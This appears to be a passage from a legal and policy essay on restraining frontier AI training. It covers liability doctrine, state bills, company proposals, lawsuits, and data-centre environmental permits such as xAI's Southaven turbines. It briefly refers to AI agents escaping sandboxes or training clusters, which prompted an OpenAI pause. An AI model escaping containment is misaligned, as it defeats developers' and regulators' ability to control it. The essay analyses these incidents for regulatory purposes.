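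In 2024, Hawaii's legislators considered a much stronger bill, SB 2572, which named the precautionary principle. It would have set up a state office for AI safety and barred anyone from deploying an AI product in Hawaii without first giving the office affirmative proof that it was safe. The bill never became law. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a persistent critic of precautionary technology law, objects that such rules treat an innovation as guilty until its maker proves it innocent. The objection is stronger against SB 2572 than against SB 1047, because SB 2572 covered AI products in general, not only the few most capable models.

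However, the proof was not due until deployment. The office would have had a general remit over development, but a company could have trained a frontier model in Honolulu and used it privately without proving anything. SB 1047, which did not invoke the precautionary principle, would have applied before deployment.

| Measure | Before or at the start of training | Internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
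| SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | Security, shutdown capability, written safety protocol | Risk assessment before any use beyond training and testing | Forbidden if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| SB 2572, Hawaii (failed 2024) | No proof required | No proof required | Forbidden without affirmative proof of safety |
| SB 53, California (signed 2025) | Developer status begins; no filing or test | Regular risk summaries to the state | Public report |
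| RAISE Act, New York (signed 2025, later amended) | No approval needed | Covered by the published framework | Public report; the original ban on unreasonably risky deployment is gone |

### Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities

Courts can also deal with training after someone is injured, by ordering compensation. Usually the injured person must show that the defendant was careless. For a few activities, such as blasting with explosives, the defendant must pay even if it took every reasonable precaution.

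The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American common law, sets two conditions for calling an activity abnormally dangerous. It must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be a matter of common usage. The older second Restatement, which many courts still use, asks a judge to weigh six factors:

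- how high the risk of harm is
- how great the harm is likely to be
- whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk
- how common the activity is
- whether it suits the place where it happens
- whether its value to the community outweighs its dangers

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that training and deploying advanced AI can meet the test. His main reason is that nobody yet knows how to ensure that a highly capable model will pursue the goals its developer intended, so a significant risk remains even when the developer is careful. The common usage condition is easier to meet, because only a handful of companies train frontier models, even though millions of people use them.

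The condition about reasonable care is harder to meet. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic and flammable chemical had leaked from a railway car near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner refused to hold the shipper strictly liable, because ordinary care in maintaining the car could have prevented the leak. A developer could likewise argue that ordinary care could have prevented a gap in a sandbox. Weil's side can point in reply to OpenAI's repeated repairs in 2026. If skilled engineers try hard and still cannot close the gaps, the risk begins to look like one that remains despite reasonable care.

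Posner also held that courts should assess the danger of the activity, not of the substance. The main objection to Weil follows from this, because the danger arguably comes from using a model rather than training it. American courts have generally refused to treat making or selling handguns as abnormally dangerous, because the injury comes from how someone later uses the gun. A developer whose model helped a terrorist would make the same argument, and the argument would probably succeed if the company had knowingly sold access to the model.

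American tort law may go further than international law when thieves cause the harm. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), thieves had set off about 80,000 pounds of explosives at a storage site near Anchorage to hide evidence of an earlier theft. Alaska's supreme court held the companies responsible for the site strictly liable, even though the thieves had acted deliberately. The International Law Commission, by contrast, reads the rules on prevention as not covering a stockpile that others deliberately use. Model weights are an imperfect analogy to explosives because they cannot go off by accident.

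Even on Weil's view, a court awards damages only after someone has been hurt, and nobody can collect damages after a catastrophe large enough to bankrupt the defendant or destroy the court. He therefore proposes adding punitive damages to smaller cases that reveal the larger risk. Suppose a type of training run has a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe that would do $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 million per run. If the same type of run has a one-in-100 chance of a lesser accident that does reach a court, each such accident would have to carry an extra $1 billion for the developer to bear the full expected cost:

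extra damages = (chance of catastrophe × harm) ÷ chance of a lesser accident

These numbers are invented, and the proposal's weak point is that real ones are hard to find. A jury would multiply a guess about probability by a guess about harm, so a tenfold error in either would change the award tenfold.

### The essays of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive published a plan for federal legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. But he wants the industry to slow down enough to do so.

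Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes five principles for regulation proposed by Anthropic's CEO. Companies at or near the frontier would have to assess risks when they begin training a new frontier model, when they begin using it internally and when they release it. Government agencies, or outside testers they license, would test the models and audit the companies. If the risk to society was unacceptable, the authorities could block a release, internal use or training under a clear procedure. They could also block training or deployment of a model that reached a given level of ability without matching safeguards. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access close to an employee's. A developer would wait roughly 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.

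The power to block training goes well beyond SB 1047 and beyond what the AI Act clearly gives the European Commission. It would also create an official decision that a court could review. The principles leave important details open, above all who sets the thresholds. Mowshowitz supports mandatory risk assessments but doubts that anyone can specify a report that an unwilling company could not game.

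Amodei disagrees with Weil on liability. He wants companies to pay for harm "when they fail to exercise reasonable care", with responsibility apportioned by fault, and he says that complying with safety legislation should not shield them. This is a negligence standard, not strict liability, so the victim would bear the loss if a careful developer's model caused harm.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment (how closely its behaviour matches what its developers intend). He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it would last longer if Anthropic was not satisfied by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Smaller research continued in the meantime. Anthropic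 will also try a 14-day version of the waiting period and has already begun assessing risks during training and internal use, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

Some readers doubted that the delay set Anthropic back. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would use its chips for later stages of training anyway. No public information rules this out. Another commenter thought a fake pause would be a serious enough deception that an employee would expose it.

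OpenAI replied within hours with *People must remain in control of the future*. Punto Informatico's *Anche OpenAI propone di limitare la superintelligenza* attributes the post to Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, and notes that it does not mention laws or government action. The post proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and these limits could change as safety methods and human abilities improve. It also proposes that developers should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Like OpenAI's safety-case guidelines, this puts the burden of proof on the developer before a model is finished.

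Altman and Brockman suggest setting the thresholds by combining other evaluations with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next fragment of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Perplexity has an advantage over total FLOP for a regulator, because engineers can measure it on saved copies of the model during pretraining and stop when the model crosses a threshold. But the result depends on the text they choose. Perplexity is also a poor guide to the effects of reinforcement learning, which can make an agent much better at breaking into computers without improving its text prediction.

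### A cap on the size of training runs

Unlike the two companies, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose to stop training at today's scale. They think that superintelligence built with current methods could kill everyone. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring of runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. States would check compliance by tracking AI chips and inspecting how their owners use them. They would also restrict research that brings superintelligence closer.

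The cap is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. A model with 30 billion weights would reach it after training on about 5.6 trillion fragments of text, so the treaty would prohibit ordinary commercial training as well as frontier training. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist and that better training methods could make the cap less effective.

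A treaty would avoid several of the legal difficulties of a claim under existing law. Its parties would have agreed to the cap, so nobody would need to prove a physical consequence or a customary rule. Including China also partly answers the objection that a ban would favour less careful states, though not the objection about lost medical benefits. The cap could be proportionate only if the danger were very grave and fairly likely in the near future, and the available evidence does not establish that likelihood.

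Others want governments to prepare for a slowdown without fixing a limit now. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests it may be good to start with domestic rules on when developers may build models above a specified capability level.

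### What a developer's own delay proves

Several plaintiffs are already trying to use developers' caution against them. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco, seeking a court order against further frontier development. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that their case is based on California's law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance. Florida has asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and eight other states want an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) found no ruling in the nonprofits' case as of 13 November.

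Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) draws much of its evidence from the defendants. It cites Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". It also cites Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, the kind of loss Weil has in mind. Courts generally allow a party's own statements as evidence against it. The plaintiffs still face other obstacles, including a rule that private claimants under this law must themselves have lost money or property.

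A delay adds little evidence that the risk is plausible. It shows that Anthropic's managers took the danger seriously enough to act, but a court following Preston's test or the German constitutional court's would want to know how the harm could happen, and the logs of escaped agents are better evidence of that. Anthropic's stated reasons help a claimant more than the delay itself, because the company said that its security and alignment fell short of the standard it wanted to meet before training the next generation of models.

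The evidence is better on whether a pause is feasible. American courts usually don't allow a defendant's repairs after an accident to be used as proof that it had been careless, because companies would otherwise hesitate to make them. The federal rule still allows such evidence to show that a precaution was feasible, if the defendant disputes that. OpenAI's September pause would fall under this rule in a case about the earlier escapes. Anthropic says that no incident prompted its delay, so the rule would not exclude evidence of the delay at all in a case about a later accident.

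Anthropic had just raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. A smaller company might not survive the same wait. Postponing a run also costs less than interrupting one, because the chips can do other work. Amodei nevertheless calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A regulator could therefore cite the delay to support a wait of about six weeks before pretraining, but not an open-ended halt.

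A company's choice also does not create a legal duty for its rivals. It is not state practice, so it cannot help form customary international law, and in negligence cases one careful firm does not set the standard for the rest. It can still influence a court. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that radio forecasts would have warned them about. Few tug owners supplied radios, but Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. If a developer rushed into pretraining with poorly guarded weights and someone stole them, the victims' lawyers would point to Anthropic's delay.

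Developers who try to make caution the norm by agreement risk being sued for it. Bot Mutiny mentions another lawsuit, which accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. A statute requiring every frontier developer to wait would remove most of that risk, because each company would be obeying the law and would not need a deal with its competitors.

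## Data centres: environmental permits as a way to reach training

No statute yet makes every frontier developer wait before training a model. But developers must house, power and cool their chips, and environmental law has covered buildings, power plants and water for decades. A case under that law can also involve a physical release of the kind the International Law Commission's rules require and an official decision that a court can review, both of which a case against training usually lacks.

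### The gas turbines at Southaven

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now belongs to SpaceX. It trains and runs its Grok models in Memphis, Tennessee, at two sites called Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. At the first, it ran as many as 35 gas turbines that the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, said had no permits. It later removed 20 and obtained permits for the other 15, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*.

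The turbines for Colossus 2 stand about a mile from the data centre, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. According to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*, the NAACP alleges that xAI installed at least 27 turbines between August and December 2025, with a combined capacity of at least 495 megawatts. The NAACP also alleges that in a year they could emit about 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides, 180 tons of fine particles and 19 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer. Earthjustice, one of the groups representing the NAACP, says in *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities* that the nearest homes are half a mile away.

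The US Clean Air Act requires a permit before anyone builds or operates a major source of pollution. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that its turbines needed no permit because they would stay on flatbed trailers and so counted as mobile. DeSoto County News contrasts this with the federal definition, under which a turbine is stationary if it is "not self-propelled or intended to be propelled while performing its function". Each turbine weighs more than 200,000 pounds and is about as long as two articulated lorries, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

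Private citizens can sue under the Act when the government does not. The NAACP sent xAI a formal warning on 13 February 2026 and sued in federal court in Mississippi two months later. It wants the court to stop the turbines until they have permits, order better pollution controls and impose penalties of up to $124,400 per day of violation, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI 'Colossus' Data Center* (2026). In May it asked for a preliminary injunction, which would stop the turbines while the case continues (Southern Environmental Law Center, *NAACP asks court for emergency action to stop illegal air pollution*, 2026). Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) reports that residents have brought a separate class action over the noise.

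In June the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side and asked the judge to dismiss it. The department argued that the armed forces depend on a version of Grok, which they had used in operations in Iran, and that only the federal government should decide whether to enforce the Act. Judge Debra Brown let the government take part but on 19 October refused to dismiss the case. Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026) quotes her as saying that Congress meant individuals to be able to sue even when governments decline to enforce the law. She added that the court "does not consider the United States' national security concerns relevant", according to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*.

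On 30 October she also rejected xAI's own request to dismiss the case, holding that the turbines are not mobile sources and that the NAACP has the right to sue. She has not yet decided whether xAI must pay or stop, and early November reports still described the injunction request as undecided. At the end of November the government asked for permission to appeal (Setty, 2026, *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*). The law firm Arnold & Porter expects higher courts to consider whether citizens can sue against the government's wishes and whether a turbine on a trailer is mobile (*Court Rejects Government's Power To Dismiss Citizen Suits*, 2026).

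### What the lawsuit has done to computing

So far the case has not visibly slowed xAI. The number of turbines rose from 27 to 69 while the case was pending. Musk said he expected about 1.2 million Nvidia Blackwell chips at Colossus 2 by the end of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*. Mississippi's regulator let some turbines run five months past its usual one-year limit because the permanent ones were late. After the October ruling, the regulator pointed out that it is not a party to the case and that the order does not bind it.

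xAI has said it will remove the temporary turbines by July 2027. Their replacement is a permanent plant of 1.2 gigawatts, and the state permitted 41 turbines for it in March 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *SpaceXAI, la causa NAACP sulle turbine a gas va avanti*. If that plant opens on time, the company will have complied with the Act and will also have more than twice the power that the original 27 turbines supplied.

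The financial penalties are small compared with the investment. Under the Clean Air Act, a single violation that lasted a whole year would cost up to about $45 million, although a court could find several violations. Separately, Mississippi's regulator found that xAI had started building a $20 billion data centre in Southaven without the permits that protect streams from construction runoff. The company told investors that the fines could reach $6.1 million, according to La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges*.

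An injunction would matter far more than a fine because the chips cannot run without power. Some large gas turbines now take more than five years to arrive, so xAI could not easily replace any it had to switch off. But losing power would affect the chatbot's users as well as any training run, and xAI could choose which work to drop.

### Impact assessment at Iver

Environmental lawyers can also intervene earlier, when a developer applies for permission to build. The property company Greystoke wanted to put a 90-megawatt data centre on a former landfill site at Iver, west of London. *Recovered appeal* (2025), the government's notice of its decision, describes two buildings totalling up to 72,000 square metres. Buckinghamshire Council refused permission, but the national government granted it in July 2025.

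Two campaign groups, Foxglove and Global Action Plan, asked the High Court to review the decision. English law requires an environmental impact assessment for projects likely to have significant effects, and officials first screen a project to see whether it needs one. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, officials concluded that Iver needed no assessment because the developer would take measures to reduce the effects, but nothing obliged the developer to take them. In January 2026 the government admitted a "serious logical error" and agreed that the court should quash the permission. Greystoke continued to oppose the claim, and the court allowed it to proceed on all grounds, according to the claimants' solicitors, Leigh Day, in *Government admits to "serious error" as permission granted for legal case* (2026).

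Gowling WLG expected the government to reconsider the application and almost certainly refuse it, which might have delayed Greystoke by two years or more. The campaigners won a milder concession from Greystoke, which accepted in April that its environmental measures must be made binding through a contract with the council (Foxglove's *Government concedes Woodlands data centre case!* (2026)). The contract would make the building cleaner but would not limit what anyone computes inside it.

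A Chilean case had a similar result. In 2024 an environmental court in Santiago partly reversed the permit for a Google data centre because the assessment of the centre's effect on groundwater had not accounted for climate change. Google gave up the water-cooled design and said it would reapply with an air-cooled one.

Rosa Curling of Foxglove wants ministers to allow new data centres only if developers can prove that the centres will not harm the climate or drinking water, or raise the price of power. This would reverse the burden of proof, as stronger versions of the precautionary principle do. In February 2026, Foxglove and five other organisations asked the government for a similar rule, which would require a full impact assessment for every data centre and require developers to show that a new one would not increase national emissions. Such a rule could stop much more construction than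 the Iver case did, whatever the data centres were for.

### The pause in Texas

On 3 August 2026, without waiting for a lawsuit, Texas governor Greg Abbott ordered the state's utility commission and ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, to audit every data centre that wanted to connect to it. Cobler (2026), in *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*, reported that approvals would stop in the meantime. On 21 September Abbott told the state's environmental agency to halt permits for data centres as well. According to the National Law Review's *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting*, he first wanted to know about the effects on the grid's reliability and security, household bills and local water, but not about the danger of AI itself.

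The pause was precautionary in form, because the state stopped approvals until it had better information, but officials struggled to carry it out. In October, campaign groups found that the environmental agency was still clearing some construction permits. The agency said it suspended them, then shut down its automated filing system and made companies apply on paper.

The permit halt also ended before ERCOT had finished its audit. Abbott lost re-election on 3 November, and about ten days later his office told the agency that ERCOT had finished gathering information on how data centres affect communities. The agency then resumed normal reviews, as La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* describes the audit as complete by then, but KEDT's *ERCOT asks data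 centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that ERCOT was still working on it in early December and planned to finish by the 10th. The first permit after the halt appears to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX data centre.

The pause applied to new connections and permits, so data centres already running could keep training models. Its effect on future computing is hard to estimate, because companies had asked to connect 474 gigawatts of new demand, more than five times the Texas grid's record load, and the head of the utility commission doubted that much of it would ever come (Kern, 2026, *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase*). ERCOT officials warned that the pause could affect their long-term demand forecast (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*). Kern finds that the projects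 that get built tend to have their own power supply, including a plant that Chevron is developing for Microsoft without a grid connection. A pause on grid connections alone does not stop such a project.

A longer halt may follow, because Abbott's successor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised to impose a moratorium when she takes office in January 2027 and keep it in place until legislators pass stricter rules.

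### The energy and emissions of one run

To estimate the environmental harm of a single training run, suppose it uses 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, fifty times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Suppose also that each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in practice and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other overheads, and that the grid emits 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour.

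| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chip time | 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 4 × 10¹⁴ | 1.25 × 10¹² chip-seconds, or about 347 million chip-hours |
| Electricity | 347 million hours × 1.4 kW | About 490 gigawatt-hours |
| Carbon dioxide | 490 million kWh × 0.4 kg | About 190,000 tonnes |

To finish in 100 days, the developer would need about 145,000 chips and a steady 200 megawatts.

Published estimates for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, point to lower emissions than the worked example. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training it took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and 310 gigawatt-hours, which would mean about 124,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide at the same 0.4 kilograms per kilowatt-hour. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 gave about 73,000 tonnes. The worked example is therefore between one and a half and three times as high as these figures. The estimates depend on how fast the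 chips ran and how clean the power was, and outsiders can only infer both.

Burning fossil fuels releases roughly 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, about 200,000 times as much as the training run in the example. A court that weighed the run's effect on the climate would have little reason to forbid it. However, the same is true of almost any single project, and many small sources together do serious damage.

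Local air pollution is a better argument. At full output for a year, the 27 turbines at Southaven would generate about 4,300 gigawatt-hours. If they powered the training run in the example, it would use about 11% of that. By the plaintiffs' estimates, the run would then account for about 190 tons of nitrogen oxides and two tons of formaldehyde, released near homes. This pollution falls under the principle of prevention rather than the precautionary principle.

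### Reporting duties in the European Union

The EU requires data centres to report their energy use but does not cap it. Under the Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023, the operator of a data centre with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment must report every year to a European database. The operator must state how much electricity and water the site uses, how much waste heat it reuses and how much of its energy is renewable. The Commission publishes the data only in aggregate. A data centre above one megawatt must also reuse its waste heat, unless the operator shows that this is technically or economically unfeasible.

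By the figures in the example, a data centre at the 500-kilowatt threshold could run about 350 chips and complete roughly 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days. The treaty drafted by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would prohibit training above that size. The register should therefore include nearly every building in the EU where a company could train a model that large within a few months, and a regulator could use it to start looking for frontier training.

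However, the entries do not show what the chips compute. A building that uses 490 gigawatt-hours might be training one frontier model, answering questions from millions of users or storing photographs. The AI Act fills part of this gap by requiring providers to include the model's known or estimated energy consumption in their technical documentation.

The Commission planned two further measures for 2026, neither of which aimed to limit training. One was a package on data-centre efficiency, with a rating scheme that would let customers compare sites. The other was a Cloud and AI Development Act, meant to help the EU at least triple its data-centre capacity within five to seven years.

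Companies in Texas have been reluctant to make such information public. ERCOT sent its survey of more than 250 questions to over 400 projects, and 95% answered, but by early December only six were willing to let it publish their individual answers. ERCOT thought many did not want to reveal their exact locations, so it offered to publish only the county. Developers may have good security reasons for this, since a building that holds frontier weights is a target for thieves. A confidential register would still let a regulator find the largest sites.

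### Emissions across borders

If a company builds a data centre abroad, another country may bear the pollution. The preprint *Extraterritorial Environmental Accountability of AI Data Centers* tries to measure this, using 247 AI-oriented projects announced between 2018 and 2025. It combines event-study statistics, which test for changes around the time of an event, with life-cycle modelling, which adds up the environmental impacts of building and running a facility.

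The preprint's main finding is that dirtier grids attract more data centres. For every extra 100 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, a place was 8.1 percentage points more likely to gain new capacity. Moderate water stress deterred investors only when the place had no carbon advantage. The preprint estimates that the projects shifted 21.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and 1.78 billion litres of freshwater use to other countries in their first year. It concludes that these shifts are enough to trigger the customary duty to prevent significant harm across borders. Fewer than one in five of the companies disclosed emissions by project.

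These numbers should be read with caution. The preprint gives the typical difference between home and host country as 348 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. Even a coal plant emits only about one kilogram per kilowatt-hour, so the unit is probably meant to be grams. The totals are also hard to reconcile. At 348 grams per kilowatt-hour, 21.4 million tonnes implies about 61 terawatt-hours of electricity, but at 0.49 litres per kilowatt-hour, the water figures imply less than 4. Medians and totals need not match exactly, but a seventeenfold gap suggests an error or an assumption that needs explaining.

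The link with dirty grids also does not show that companies move to escape environmental rules. Places with many coal and gas plants may have power available sooner, or cheaper land. The legal conclusion also goes too far, because a total for 247 projects in many countries does not show that any one state caused significant harm to another, which is what the duty concerns. The ICJ's 2025 climate opinion gives the argument a little support because it applied that duty to greenhouse gases, but a claimant would still have to connect a particular state's conduct to the damage.

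The preprint does support the more modest worry that a strict rule in one place may send computing elsewhere. Colossus 2 shows how short the move can be. Its chips are in Tennessee and its turbines are in Mississippi, so Mississippi's regulator, rather than Tennessee's, decides on the exhaust.

### What a permit measures

A data centre meets legal tests that are hard to apply to training itself. Operating one is an activity the law recognises, the harm is physical, the evidence is strong, and the remedy is familiar. But the permit depends on how much electricity and water the building uses and how much exhaust it emits, and these measurements don't show whether the model can break into a hospital's computers.

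The environmental danger can fall while the danger from the model rises. If the developer in the example used a grid that emitted 0.05 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, the run would release about 24,000 tonnes instead of 190,000 and produce the same model. More efficient chips would also cut emissions, but they would make the next, larger run cheaper. A company that met every environmental requirement might therefore be able to train more capable models sooner.

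Environmental permits largely fail to reach small training runs. A run a hundredth of the size in the example would need about two megawatts for 100 days, which a developer could rent inside an ordinary data centre that already has all its permits. For the same reason, a run like ROME's would probably need no new permit.

Environmental permits also come at the wrong time. Officials decide whether to permit a data centre years before anyone designs most of the models it will train, and the permit usually lasts much longer than any one model stays at the frontier. A later decision to switch off unpermitted turbines could interrupt a training run, but it would interrupt a dangerous one only by chance.

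Since 2014, EU law has required environmental impact assessments to cover the harm that could result if a project is vulnerable to major accidents or disasters. A campaigner could argue that an AI agent's escape from a training cluster is such an accident. No court appears to have accepted the argument. The lawmakers had floods, earthquakes and industrial accidents in mind, and a developer would answer that it cannot assess a model that does not exist yet. Even if the argument succeeded, the authority would only have to consider the danger and could still approve the building.

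If a data centre met its limits on air, water and noise, a court would probably find no threat of serious damage, whatever the neighbours feared about AI. The court in *Telstra v Hornsby* found no such threat from a phone mast.

### Permits for an improper purpose

Suppose a state's environmental agency believes that a developer is about to train a model it cannot control. The agency has no power to regulate AI, but it must decide on a permit for the developer's turbines. It refuses the permit, citing a level of nitrogen oxide emissions that it would have accepted from a steelworks.

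The developer would have a good case. In *Padfield v Minister of Agriculture* (1968), Britain's highest court held that a minister must use a statutory power to promote the purpose for which Parliament gave it. American courts set aside decisions that rest on factors Congress did not intend an agency to consider. In 2019 the US Supreme Court blocked a new census question because the government's stated reason for it was contrived. EU law treats misuse of powers as a separate ground for annulment. Any email in which an official mentioned superintelligence would be strong evidence against the agency, as would the comparison with the steelworks.

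Judge Brown's remark about national security supports the same conclusion. If Grok's military value is irrelevant to whether a turbine needs a permit, Grok's danger should be irrelevant too. The remark has limited authority because she made it when deciding whether the government could end the lawsuit, but a court would find it awkward to consider AI's dangers while ignoring its military value.

The objection is weaker when the environmental ground is sound. An agency that would refuse any plant with the same emissions may refuse this one, even if some of its officials are also glad to slow the developer down. Courts differ on mixed motives, and in England an improper purpose can make a decision unlawful if it materially influenced the result. An agency is safest if it applies the same limits to every applicant and writes down its reasons.

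Private claimants have more freedom, because a court asks whether the defendant broke the law and whether the claimant has the right to sue, but seldom why the claimant cares. Someone who fears human extinction can bring a case about nitrogen oxides if they live near the turbines and breathe the exhaust. But they can win only the remedies available under the Clean Air Act. Once the developer has obtained its permit and installed its filters, the case ends and the developer can continue training.

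A legislature could remove the objection by giving permit authorities an explicit mandate over AI. It could, for example, require anyone who runs a data centre above 100 megawatts to report large training runs, secure any model weights stored there and be able to cut power to a run on request. SB 1047 would have placed a similar shutdown duty on companies that rent out large clusters. The authority could then ask about the model directly, and it would need staff who understand machine learning as well as air quality.
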